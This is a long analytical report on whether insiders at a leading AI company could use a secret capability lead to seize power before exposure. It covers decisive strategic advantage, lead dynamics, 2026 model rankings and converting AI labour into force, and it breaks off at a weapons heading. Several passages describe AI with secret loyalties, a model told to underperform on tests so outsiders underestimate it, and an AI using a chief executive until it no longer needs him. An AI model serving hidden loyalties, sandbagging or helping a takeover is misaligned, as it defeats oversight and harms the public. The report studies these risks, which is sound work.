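# Decisive strategic advantage from a private AI lead, and whether it would put a power grab beyond the reach of exposure

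## What is a decisive strategic advantage, and why might it be the finish line of a secret power grab?

A decisive strategic advantage is "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about what might happen once machines become smarter than people. Grace (2014) quotes his definition in *Superintelligence 7*, notes for an online reading group on the book.

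Most people who use the term have states in mind, usually the United States and China, but it also comes up in a worry about private companies. A leading AI company might have systems in its data centres well ahead of anything its government or competitors possess. A few of the people who run or work at the company might use those systems to take illegitimate control of a country or the world, which would be an insider power grab. At first the plotters would have no army, and exposure (the moment when people able to act against the plan learn of it and believe it) would probably end in arrests. According to the argument, they need to stay hidden only until the company's AI is so far ahead that nobody could stop them, even with full knowledge of the plan.

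### Where the idea comes from

The idea goes back to an argument that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965. A machine that far surpassed any human at every intellectual activity would also surpass us at designing machines, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an intelligence explosion, and the term now covers any rapid acceleration of AI progress caused by AI doing AI research. The result might be superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every field. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* traces the idea of an intelligence explosion from Good through the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who popularised it in the 1990s, to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of AI safety, who thought the whole process might take days or even hours.

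A capability lead is how far one developer's best AI is ahead of its rivals', measured in months or in what the systems can do. If progress feeds on itself, as in Good's loop, a modest lead could widen instead of closing, though by how much is disputed.

Nine years before *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, used the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and could control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. The concept is broader than world government. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that everybody enforced on everybody else. But a government of the whole Earth would not count if independent space colonies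 lay within reach. Bostrom thought that an agency with a decisive lead in AI could form a singleton by using its superiority to stop others from catching up, and that this agency might be an elite group or one individual.

So a singleton is one thing the holder of a decisive strategic advantage might create with it. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry in the topic guide of an online forum for effective altruists, notes that the advantage is relative to the agent's situation, because a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The same holds over much shorter spans, so a company's plotters would need a large enough lead on the day they act over everyone who might oppose them, including opponents with good AI of their own. Grace points out that all the copies of one AI could together outproduce the rest of humanity and still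 give nobody a decisive advantage, because different customers control different copies. To matter for a power grab, the capability has to be under one command.

Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, proposed the term "major strategic advantage" for a lower level of advantage that is still sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to society. Sotala had rogue AI in mind, but human plotters could also reach this level. A group that did could cause terrible damage when cornered, even though it would not be able to win.

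### Having it, being willing to use it, having used it

People often run these together, and the question of secrecy depends on keeping them apart.

The usual illustration is the early Cold War. For some years after 1945, only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Pimpale recounts that several hawks, including senior officers, wanted a preventive war before the Soviet Union caught up. President Eisenhower objected to the death toll, saying, "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." The bombs of the time probably would not have been enough for world domination. If they would have been, the United States had a decisive strategic advantage, but its leaders declined to use it and no singleton followed.

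Bostrom expected human groups to hesitate more than a machine would because of costs, risk and mutual suspicion. If sixty members of a conspiracy of a hundred could shut out the other forty, each of the sixty has to wonder whether thirty-five of them will then shut out the other twenty-five. Writers on insider power grabs, though, usually assume that the insider is willing to act. The AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a scenario from a group that forecasts AI development, posits a power-hungry chief executive who acts when the opportunity comes, and leaves readers to decide how dubious that is.

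Using a decisive advantage takes time. A capability lead is software on somebody's computers, and the plotters must turn it into force, then turn force into lasting political control. This report calls that process conversion. Conversion time is how long it takes, counted from the day the lead exists, and response time is how long opponents need, after exposure, to stop the plan. The point of no return is the moment after which exposure can no longer lead to the plan's defeat. It need not be the day the lead becomes large enough to give a decisive advantage. For example, if conversion would take a year and a government could seize the data centres in a week, plotters exposed on the first day of that year would lose, however capable their AI.

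### A stricter test, and weapons that work only in the dark

Pimpale finds Bostrom's definition too loose to judge cases by. He instead defines an actor as having a decisive strategic advantage if it can unilaterally stop everyone else from developing technology stronger than its own while it continues to develop its own, and plausibly has the political will to do so.

The definition has changed in two ways. First, the holder must now be willing to use its advantage, because a weapon its owner would never fire, even in retaliation, can hardly count. Whether a weapon is decisive may therefore depend on who owns it. Pimpale's example is an engineered disease that kills 99% of humanity and spares a chosen few, which a terrorist group might accept and a democracy could not. Second, victory no longer requires governing anyone at first. The holder has to stop its rivals from advancing while it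 continues to advance, and Pimpale argues that this eventually leads to domination. The holder does not have to fight either. A treaty that pooled AI development in one international project and punished defectors harshly would give the advantage to the project's leaders.

Winning "eventually" may be good enough for a state that can wait behind its own borders. It is harder for a handful of people in an office building, who would have to survive until then and whose computers could be seized under a search warrant. The stricter test is still useful because it replaces a vague picture of omnipotence with something an observer could check, namely whether these people can stop everyone else from catching up and whether they would.

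Pimpale's more important contribution to the question of exposure is a distinction between public and covert capabilities. A public capability still works when everyone knows about it. Nuclear weapons are the standard example, and they are useful mostly because others know about them, since a threat may be enough to make others back down. A covert capability works only while it stays secret, because opponents who learned of it would neutralise it. Pimpale's example is a drone swarm that an AI lab hides from the state.

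That example is a problem for the idea of a finish line. People with a covert capability may have enough, in one sense, to overpower their opponents. But they still need secrecy as much as ever, because they could lose everything if someone exposes the capability before they use it. Pimpale adds that usually only nation-states have public capabilities, whereas private actors can have covert ones. If that is right, a company is most likely to build up the kind of strength that exposure destroys. Its insiders could stop worrying about discovery only after they had used the capability or turned it into something that works even when others know about it.

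### The government next door

A power grab could succeed well short of world domination. A domestic advantage is the ability to overpower one's own government but not every other state.

A state that pulls ahead in AI already has an army, a territory and the legal right to use force, and its most dangerous opponents are abroad. A company lacks all three, and its chips, electricity supply and staff are within reach of the police where it operates, so the first obstacle it faces is the government there. Grace's summary of Bostrom lists regulation and expropriation among the things that can reduce a frontrunner's lead, and notes that large powers that saw an intelligence explosion coming might want to monitor the projects or take them over. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who contributed a dissenting section to the same notes, went further in the discussion below them. He thought an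 economically dominant firm was much more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to start seizing the world's resources without serious repercussions.

Governments already pressure AI companies over conduct far less serious than treason. After Anthropic refused to waive restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. According to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won’t Be Won by the Best Model*, this was the first time an authority historically reserved for foreign adversaries had been used against an American company. Anthropic sued, as a company does when it is still subject to a government's power.

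In one respect the domestic threshold is much lower than the global one. Anyone who wants to dominate other nuclear powers has to deal with their second strike, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* treats disarming every other state's nuclear forces, without suffering unacceptable damage in return, as one way of achieving a decisive strategic advantage. A home government's warheads, by contrast, are of little use against a company located among its own citizens. Plotters at home have to worry about soldiers, judges, civil servants and their own colleagues.

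AI matters here because it might replace those colleagues. Coups have always needed many people, any of whom could refuse to take part or inform on the plotters. AI could remove that obstacle through singular loyalty, where AI workers or weapons openly obey one person or a small group above law and institution, or through secret loyalty, where an AI appears to serve its institution while covertly serving someone else. The AI Futures Project builds its scenario on secret loyalties but points out that hiding them may be unnecessary, because a chief executive could shape the training so that the AI's ultimate loyalty is half visible, and the staff who notice might be loyal themselves or feel powerless to intervene.

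A group that captured the government of a nuclear-armed state would control its army and nuclear arsenal, and could then stop or try to take over the rest of the world. There may therefore be two finish lines, one domestic and one global. Once the group passes the domestic one, fellow citizens who learn the truth can no longer undo the takeover. Foreign governments can still act until the group passes the global one, after which it no longer matters who knows.

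### The argument in steps

Laid out in order, with the questions on which each step depends, the finish-line argument runs as follows.

1. *Insiders at an AI company can build a large capability lead in secret.* This depends on how far ahead the company would have to be, whether it could stay there with rivals in pursuit, and how long outsiders would fail to notice.
2. *A large enough lead overpowers all opponents.* This depends on how a lead in AI could become force, why it might convert poorly into physical control, and whether its holder would still need many people to cooperate. Earlier technological leads supply the historical evidence.
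3. *Whoever can overpower all opponents need not fear discovery.* This depends on what a government or a rival could do after finding out, and on when exposure would stop mattering.
4. *Therefore the plotters need secrecy only until their lead is large enough.*

The three premises imply the conclusion as long as "can overpower" means the same thing throughout, but its meaning can easily shift. A large lead might well let its holder defeat every opponent if given an uninterrupted year to build weapons and install loyal people. But discovery stops mattering only if the holder could defeat them starting now, with the opponents alert and the weapons perhaps unbuilt. In this second sense, the claim about discovery is nearly true by definition, and what remains is to show that an AI lead could ever confer that much power. In the first sense, such a lead is more plausible, but the plotters would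 still need to hide their preparations.

### Who believes it

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into camps. One camp holds the "dominance doctrine", the belief that the first actor to develop sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power over all others. The paper documents this view with writings by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) reached a wide audience in Washington. Aschenbrenner and Amodei are mostly concerned with democracies and China, but Amadori and colleagues also apply the doctrine within a single country. They argue that whoever controls a superintelligence could subvert any existing political or military authority, so a state might win the race abroad but fall to a "snap coup" at home.

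Members of the AI Futures Project have made personal guesses at the chance that a company's chief executive will use AI to become dictator, provided that AI itself does not take over. Their guesses range from 2% to 20%, and are higher if small groups count as well. The scenario also assumes that one company has a commanding lead, and the team believes that an appropriately concerned government should be able to prevent such a takeover.

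Sceptics who hold what Amadori and colleagues call the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over much human work without giving any one actor the military technology to prevail over all others. Christiano objected in 2014 that new technologies usually spread, and that small groups with an edge tend to fall behind bigger ones. Other sceptics accept that superintelligence would be overwhelmingly powerful but doubt that a human would be giving it orders. The AI Futures Project concedes that a chief executive seizing power with a loyal AI looks basically identical from the outside to an AI using a chief executive until it no longer needs him, and that he might not be able to tell the difference either.

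## How far ahead would a company have to be, and could it stay there?

An AI lead may give a company a decisive strategic advantage only over rivals who are far behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that any one level of capability makes AI decisive. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches the most competent humans in every cognitive field.) Believers in an AI race seem to assume that the first developer to reach some level will have a decisive advantage over everyone with weaker AI, even a rival one level behind. But progress may be too continuous for any single step to matter that much. Very advanced AI might well be decisive against opponents who have only today's systems, yet give no such power over opponents who are slightly behind. The paper pictures frontier AI progress as a series of numbered levels, on which a developer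 at level 30 might be able to overpower a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29.

If that is right, plotters cannot tell from their own test results whether their lead is large enough, because that depends on what everyone else has, including unannounced systems. Their lead can also shrink if others improve and they don't. A government with no advanced AI of its own could hire the second-best company, so the plotters have to measure their lead against that company's best system, not the software the police use.

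Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give no figure for how far ahead a company would have to be, and the numbers 30 and 15 are only illustrations. They suggest that a decisive advantage over other states might require a lead large enough to undermine nuclear deterrence. A domestic advantage would presumably require a smaller lead, though nobody has shown how much smaller.

### What a three-month lead is worth

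*Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) explains how a company might get that far ahead even if its lead, measured in months, never grows. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years, and Cotra finds ChatGPT and Claude fairly interchangeable. But the importance of a few months' lead depends on how much progress happens in that time. If AI enormously accelerates AI research, a few months could bring as much improvement as years once did. Cotra thinks there is a good chance that a company leading by a few months around the time AI matches human AI researchers will quickly develop systems vastly more powerful than any competitor's. If that company were Anthropic, she writes, everyone else might have to rely on Claude to protect them from Claude.

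*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that research would speed up greatly because the total cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. Research effort across the world grows by less than 5% a year, and while the AI part is tiny, its growth barely affects the total. Once the AI part rivals the human part, the total grows at something like the AI's pace.

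If a follower retraces the leader's path exactly, three months later, the size of the lead depends on how fast capability grows. When capability doubles every six months, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower (2^(3/6)). When it doubles every month, the leader is 8 times as capable (2^3). Both rates have some basis. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, cites estimates that better software has recently been equivalent to doubling computing power about every six months, and that automating AI research could shorten this to one or two months.

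Growth could also be hyperbolic, meaning that the doubling time keeps shrinking. In a simple version, capability equals 1 divided by the time left until some fixed date. The follower's date comes three months after the leader's, so the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's is the follower's remaining time divided by the leader's. When the leader has twelve months left, it is 15/12, or 1.25, times as capable as the follower. With one month left it is 4 times as capable, and with one week left it is 14 times as capable (counting three months as thirteen weeks).

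| How capability grows | Leader's capability as a multiple of a rival's three months behind |
|---|---|
| Doubles every six months | 1.4 |
| Doubles every two months | 2.8 |
| Doubles every month | 8 |
| Hyperbolic, twelve months before the date | 1.25 |
| Hyperbolic, one month before | 4 |
| Hyperbolic, one week before | 14 |

These are illustrations, and nobody knows how much power a lead measured in such units would give a company. The size of a lead also depends on the unit chosen. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates growth of more than thirtyfold a year, counting extra computing power and improvements made after the main training run as well as better algorithms. By that measure, a three-month lead is already a factor of about 2.3, and no company has been able to overpower others with such a lead.

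OpenAI trained GPT-4 with between 100,000 and a million times as much effective computing power as it had used about four years earlier for GPT-2, a model that could barely write coherently. That increase is 17 to 20 doublings, while an eightfold lead is only three. For a three-month lead to equal the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4, capability would have to double about every five days. The estimates Sytsma cites would be sufficient for Cotra's argument if an eightfold lead gives a decisive advantage, but if it takes a gap like the one between GPT-2 and GPT-4, the argument requires much faster acceleration.

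The ratio also leaves out how long the advantage lasts. Suppose AI progress is fast until the leader hits a limit because it runs out of chips or workable ideas. A follower three months behind reaches the same limit three months later, which ends the lead. Plotters with a conversion time of a year would then spend the last nine months facing opponents with equally good AI, unless they had used the first three to stop those opponents from advancing.

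Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that, even in an intelligence explosion, a person or group has a decisive advantage only while they control the AI that provides it, and that very fast, careless development makes them more likely to lose control. A company's insiders are therefore least likely to benefit from a three-month lead in the conditions where that lead would matter most.

### Would the gap in months stay the same?

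Cotra takes the gap in months as given. An older debate was about whether it would hold.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a company could gain such an advantage without a sudden leap by a single project. He accepted, for the sake of argument, the view that AI would transform the world as the Industrial Revolution did, with progress spread across many companies and countries, but 10 to 100 times faster. Since industrialisation, he reasoned, a great power thirty years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world, so at the faster pace a lead of between about four months and three years should be enough. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology. A company might keep one by hoarding its discoveries, because leaks and spying depend on human beings and would not speed up nearly as much as the research.

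Christiano replied in the comments that this was plausible for a major world power but not for a company. A company sells its technology to pay for more research and computers. If it hoards the technology, it gives up that income while the economy is growing very fast, and rivals that sell theirs will outgrow it. Investors can carry a loss-making project for some years today, but in a boom like that, investors who were rich one year might be poor the next. To own more computing power than everyone else put together, the project would already have to account for a large part of the world's spending, and by then it would look more like a coalition of states. A government can avoid this problem because it can tax the whole booming economy to fund a project that sells nothing.

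Kokotajlo later found a different mistake, which he said none of his critics had caught. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he wrote, "My original argument was wrong." He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. He pictures two identical cars accelerating up a motorway ramp, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The same happens when every project relies on its own discoveries, which is the situation Cotra has in mind.

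If the leading project makes only 10% of the discoveries it uses and gets the other 90% from public sources, those sources also speed up its rivals. Its lead in discoveries still grows slightly, but its lead in time shrinks dramatically. Secrets that would take rivals three months to rediscover at today's pace would take them nine days if everyone moved ten times faster.

Much depends on where AI speeds up research. If this happens inside one company and the results stay there, the company can stay the same number of months ahead while its lead in capability grows very quickly. If the results spread through papers, products and freely available models, the lead in months disappears. Kokotajlo guessed that one corporation with 30% of the strategically relevant research, at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, would probably have enough for a decisive advantage. He imagined the company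 taking over the US government through AI-assisted lobbying and activism, and perhaps some skulduggery, rather than fighting the United States. Such a takeover might take a smaller lead than a war would.

### Leads that fade and leads that grow

Sytsma tries to treat this more systematically by distinguishing temporary leads, which end when rivals copy, invest and catch up, from leads that reinforce themselves. He calls the second condition a decisive economic advantage.

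His model tracks the gaps between two competing economies, a leader and a follower, in AI quality, AI use and hardware. Most of these gaps tend to close on their own, but they also affect one another. Better AI is used more widely, and wider use brings experience that improves the AI and income to buy more chips. When these feedbacks are stronger than the tendency to close, even a modest lead keeps growing.

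A lead can sustain itself in three ways. The first is an intelligence explosion. The second is what Sytsma calls a development flywheel, in which use improves the technology and better technology increases use. The gaps in use and technology grow if the product of the two feedbacks' strengths exceeds the product of the rates at which the gaps fade. If both gaps fade at a rate of 0.2 a year, the feedbacks need a product above 0.04. The third is reinvestment. When chips are scarce, the richer side can buy more of them, so the shortage protects the leader even though it slows everyone down.

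Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly drawn values. In about a fifth, the follower caught up or was on course to do so. In about half, the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within twenty years. These extreme cases took around ten years on average to reach that gap, and 96% of them included an intelligence explosion. The initial head start ranged from three months to two years, and its length made almost no difference to whether the gap would eventually close. Among the runs in which the gap widened, however, a longer head start made extreme outcomes more common.

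We should not read these shares as probabilities. Sytsma drew the number that governs self-improvement from a range between −0.30 and 0.50. Every positive value counts as an intelligence explosion, so more than 60% of the draws assumed one. The model also leaves out alliances, political responses and loss of control over the AI.

The framework is also about whole economies, not companies. An income gap that takes ten years to become overwhelming would be no use to a few conspirators hoping to stay unnoticed. Still, it suggests looking at what causes a company's lead as well as how long the lead is. A company that is two months ahead because its AI is doing research that rivals cannot match may be more dangerous than one that is six months ahead because it bought its chips early, since the early buyer will probably lose its lead when the others get theirs. The cause also matters to anyone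 trying to intervene. In the simulations, once the leader's income was five times the follower's, the strongest attempt to deny the leader chips and supplies prevented a hundredfold gap in 12% of the runs with an intelligence explosion, compared with 93% of the runs without one.

### The leads of 2026

The public record for 2026 shows small leads that changed hands often. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) combines a set of evaluations into an Intelligence Index, which AI companies like to cite. In February, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led the index by four points (The Decoder, *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index at less*). By June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was about five points ahead of the best model from any other company (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much for 5.7 percent more*).

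Google then appeared to drop out of the race. At the start of September its best model ranked tenth, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days but its flagship* (2026), and the flagship it had promised for June had not arrived. SemiAnalysis' *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking* pointed to departures and badly allocated computing power, and put Google's odds of reaching the frontier again at zero. But Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) recorded Google drawing level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 30 September. On 28 October Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place, one point ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and two ahead of GPT-6 Astra, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model, narrowly beating Claude Opus* (2026).

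Carbon led only until November, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed it with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. By then Artificial Analysis ranked an OpenAI model second. Google's next release, Gemini 4 Neon, scored 61, according to a company slide that the software developer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog.

Google went from tenth to first in eight weeks, though its researchers presumably did not improve that much in that time. The ranking covers only released models, so a developer can rank low the day before it launches a strong one. Outsiders could therefore badly underestimate a company plotting a power grab, but the plotters could also underestimate a rival. The points are a poor measure of power, and Artificial Analysis revises the index from time to time, so a five-point lead in June and a four-point lead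 in November are not strictly comparable. Still, these figures give no reason to conclude that one company is pulling away from the rest.

The best models with openly downloadable weights are Chinese, and they are some months behind the leading models. In February, when Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 57 points, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5 had 50. The gap can disappear on particular skills. In October, Artificial Analysis found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, beat Gemini 4 Carbon on a test of office-style knowledge work. Open weights matter for a power grab because anyone with enough chips can run them, including a government that the leading company has stopped serving. The plotters' opponents will therefore have at least the best open-weight model, and these models keep improving.

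#### The Mythos lead

The most striking lead of the year was in hacking. In April, Anthropic restricted its new Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because the model was so good at breaking into software. In June, Cotra wrote that AI was finding such a range of weaknesses in important software that developers needed their own AI to patch them in time.

Rivals seem to have needed about five months to catch up, although the evidence is indirect. By the end of September OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra, which scored 100% on the ExploitBench test, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. A month later Google reported that Carbon beat other models on cybersecurity tests by fairly wide margins, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon promises 'significant leap' in AI coding and cybersecurity*. In November OpenAI offered approved security customers GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that had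 found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox during testing.

None of these is a direct comparison with Mythos Preview, and a perfect score doesn't show how much more a model could do. Anthropic had also moved on to a successor, Mythos 5, by June, so a rival that matched the April model in September had not necessarily caught up. Still, Anthropic led by several months in a skill with obvious military uses, and that lead gave it nothing close to a decisive advantage. If anything, this supports Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's suspicion that a decisive lead has to be large.

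#### Is AI-led research widening the gaps?

AI companies already use AI to build AI. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) report in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that Google was already generating more than a quarter of its new code with AI, and that in March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive thought AI might be writing essentially all code within a year. But writing code is only part of research, and work that AI speeds up may still have to wait for computing power and human decisions.

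The public rankings don't show AI-led research widening the gaps between companies. If it were already pulling one company away from its competitors, Google should have found it harder to catch up this year, but it rose from tenth place to first. However, the rankings only cover models that outsiders have tested, and the most important models may not be among them.

### Models that stay inside

Internal deployment means that a company makes an AI system available only to itself. Stix and colleagues expect companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, and never to release some of them. AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable labour, so a model that can do their job may be worth more to the company if used internally than if sold. The company furthest ahead can automate the most research and so extend its lead, while selling the model would only help competitors.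 Stix and colleagues warn that power could build up this way without anyone outside the company detecting it.

The visible gap between internal and released models has so far been mostly a gap in access. Gemini 4 Carbon topped the public rankings when only selected users could run it. Claude Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 share the same base model, according to The Decoder, and the public version has extra safeguards that send some sensitive requests to a weaker model. In both cases the company announced the stronger system, so governments and rivals knew roughly what it could do. A secret lead would require a model so much better than anything announced that outsiders were wrong about the company's whole position, and public rankings would not show it.

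There are limits to how long a company could keep this up, and Christiano's point about money applies here too. The leading developers spend enormous sums on computing and need customers to pay for it. A company could sell its second-best model while using the best one for research, which may be the most plausible way to combine a hidden lead with a healthy income. But the second-best model still has to beat what rivals are selling. When rivals release something better every few weeks, as they did in the autumn of 2026, the hidden model has to stay well ahead of a fast-moving public frontier, and the company has to keep giving customers models close to its best.

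Cotra proposes a law requiring companies to offer for sale any model they use internally, with a third party checking that they do. A company could still be ahead, but the government and everyone else would have access to the same AI as its insiders. She prefers this to trying to keep several companies equally advanced, which is hard to arrange and would leave each of them less time for safety work.

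### What wears a lead down

The quickest way to close a gap is to steal the leader's model. A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file and has the chips and skill to run it gains the leader's capability at once. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level security scale on which only a developer at the top level can withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and quick fixes over a few months are very unlikely to get them to four or five. AI might help them improve their security faster, but it would also help thieves.

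Theft does less to reduce a company's lead in a fast takeoff. If capability doubles every month, a copy stolen three months ago is one-eighth as capable as the current model, so the thief has to keep stealing or use the stolen model to do equally good research. The effect also depends on who the thief is. If China copied an American company's best model, the company's insiders would find it much harder to dominate the world, but they might keep their full advantage over the US government unless China shared the model with it.

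Distillation is slower and needs no break-in. A competitor asks the leader's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Developers have accused one another of this, and Anthropic built filters into Fable 5 to catch requests that look like distillation. The method works only on a model that outsiders can use, so a company can protect its best system by keeping it to itself, though a competitor could still distil the second-best one.

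People also carry ideas, and have probably been the main leak for most of the industry's history. A researcher who changes employers cannot take the weights but does know which approaches worked and which failed. SemiAnalysis blamed Google's decline partly on the many departures from its reinforcement learning teams, which train models by rewarding good results. With Gemini 4, Google then showed that a laboratory with enough computing power can recover from such losses. As AI takes over more of the research, fewer people will understand how the best systems work, so departing employees should leak less. Kokotajlo's assumption that leaks will not keep pace with research looks most reasonable for this kind of leak.

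Lastly, a leader may slow down on its own. If each improvement takes more computing power and data than the one before, advancing the frontier takes more resources than following, and followers get closer even without new ideas of their own. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take this as their sceptical starting point. The main counterargument is that better algorithms might not run into the same diminishing returns. Each AI could find more efficient ways to train the next, for as long as large efficiency gains remain. Philosophers and forecasters disagree about how long that would be, and evidence from human research teams may not settle it, because those teams could not grow by copying their researchers.

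Rivals who could not catch up might turn to sabotage, and governments have stronger means. But all these ways of closing a gap take time. Spies have to get in, new employees have to settle in, and competitors have to collect the leading model's answers and train on them. At the 2026 pace of research, followers have had enough time to catch up, and public leads have lasted weeks or months. If research sped up tenfold but spying and recruiting did not, a company could keep a three-month lead for about as long as it does now, but that lead would contain ten times as much progress.

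## How could a lead in AI be turned into force?

Plotters who kept such a lead would still have only software and, perhaps, the computers it runs on. People who think the plotters could turn that lead into force usually begin their argument with labour. A company whose AI is as good as its best engineers can have as many AI engineers as its chips can run, and put them to work on weapons, hacking or politics.

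*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) sets out this case in detail. It considers AI that surpasses top human experts in weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking, which it describes as far beyond the systems of 2025. Heads of state and generals could also use such AI to seize power, and some of the routes suit them better than they suit company executives.

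### A workforce in a data centre

Davidson and colleagues estimate the size of this workforce by dividing the computing power of the largest AI company in 2030 by that of a human brain. They assume, based on a forecast by the research group Epoch AI, that the company will have the equivalent of 100 million Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of 2 × 10^15 arithmetic operations a second (FLOP/s) and used at 40% of capacity. That comes to about 10^23 FLOP/s. Estimates for the brain range from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, so the company could run between one million and ten billion copies of a human-level worker.

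An AI can also work all 8,760 hours of the year, nearly five times as many as the average American employee, so the copies would do the work of 5 million to 50 billion people. The company could instead run a tenth as many copies at ten times the speed, and each could do a month's thinking in a day.

Davidson and colleagues conclude that one company could put more labour into military research, hacking and strategy than the whole world does today, "by orders of magnitude". That holds for most of the range but is doubtful at the low end of 5 million extra workers, which is a quarter of the world's roughly 20 million full-time researchers. They might still outnumber everyone who works on weapons, but probably not by orders of magnitude.

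The chips are also a long way off. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic probably had more than 1 million, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google, the largest owner, holds about 5 million, roughly a quarter of the world's total. The forecast for 2030 gives one company about five times as much computing power as the whole world had in these estimates. To reach that level by the end of 2030, OpenAI would have to multiply its computing power by about 2.3 every year.

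The same division works for today's companies:

| Computing power (H100-equivalents) | Workers if a brain does 10^17 FLOP/s | If 10^15 | If 10^13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, end of 2025 (1.7 million) | 14,000 | 1.4 million | 140 million |
| Google, whole company (5 million) | 40,000 | 4 million | 400 million |
| Largest AI company in 2030, as forecast (100 million) | about 1 million | about 100 million | about 10 billion |

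If the forecast is ten times too high, the workforce would be ten times smaller. That matters much less than the uncertainty about the brain, which spans a factor of ten thousand.

The most important assumption is that AI gets as much useful work out of each operation as a brain does. Davidson and colleagues think AI may eventually do better, because it can learn from far more text than a person could read in a lifetime and AI researchers would keep finding ways to make it more efficient. AI has not yet caught up with the brain, but the gap is closing fast. In November 2026, Paul Christiano cited a test built from freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours. The share of these jobs that AI did acceptably rose from under 2% to about 40% in a year, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026).

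The calculation also gives the plotters every chip the company has, although in practice many of those chips serve customers.

#### Who owns the chips, and who gives the orders?

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent most of it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* explains. Their AI workforce would therefore run on chips that other companies could switch off, even without knowing what the chips were computing. Insiders at Google, which owns its chips, would have one fewer outside party to worry about.

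A large workforce helps plotters only if they command it and others have nothing comparable. Davidson and colleagues expect access to the best AI to narrow in two ways. Fewer companies may stay at the frontier as costs rise, governments centralise AI development and research speeds up. (They cite a 40% chance that the first four months of fully automated AI research bring three years' worth of progress.) Within the leading company, fewer people may be able to use the best models freely.

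Access to models could also narrow without any change in the market. Companies already keep research versions of their models without the usual safeguards. As these grow more dangerous, managers have good reasons to restrict them, but a chief executive could demand unmonitored access, citing productivity or legal risk. If AI then replaces the researchers, the employees who would have noticed what the models can do will be gone. The few people left could tell a loyal model to do badly on tests so that outsiders underestimate it.

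### How much force does a coup need?

A coup needs very little force if the rest of the army does not intervene. Davidson and colleagues cite three examples: about 150 soldiers overthrew President Léon M'Ba of Gabon in the 1960s, 60 troops deposed President Christophe Soglo of Dahomey in 1967, and only ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Other units may hold back because they fear bloodshed, do not know what is happening, or believe the plotters have already won.

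Gabon is an awkward example, because French troops put M'Ba back in office within days. The plotters had overpowered their own government but not a foreign power that cared about the result.

Still, a company's insiders could seize power without matching the whole army if they had enough force to take the centre of government and some way to keep everyone else from intervening. Preventing intervention may be harder for them than it was for the soldiers in Ghana. An officer who hears that a fellow officer has seized the palace may wait to see who wins, but he has less reason to wait if a software company has seized it with drones.

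A head of state could have the army's autonomous weapons built to obey him personally, but that helps an AI company's insiders only if he is on their side. The insiders could also build autonomous weapons of their own, secretly make the weapons the state buys loyal to them, or hack those weapons. If the state's forces still consist mostly of people, only building their own weapons works.

### Building weapons

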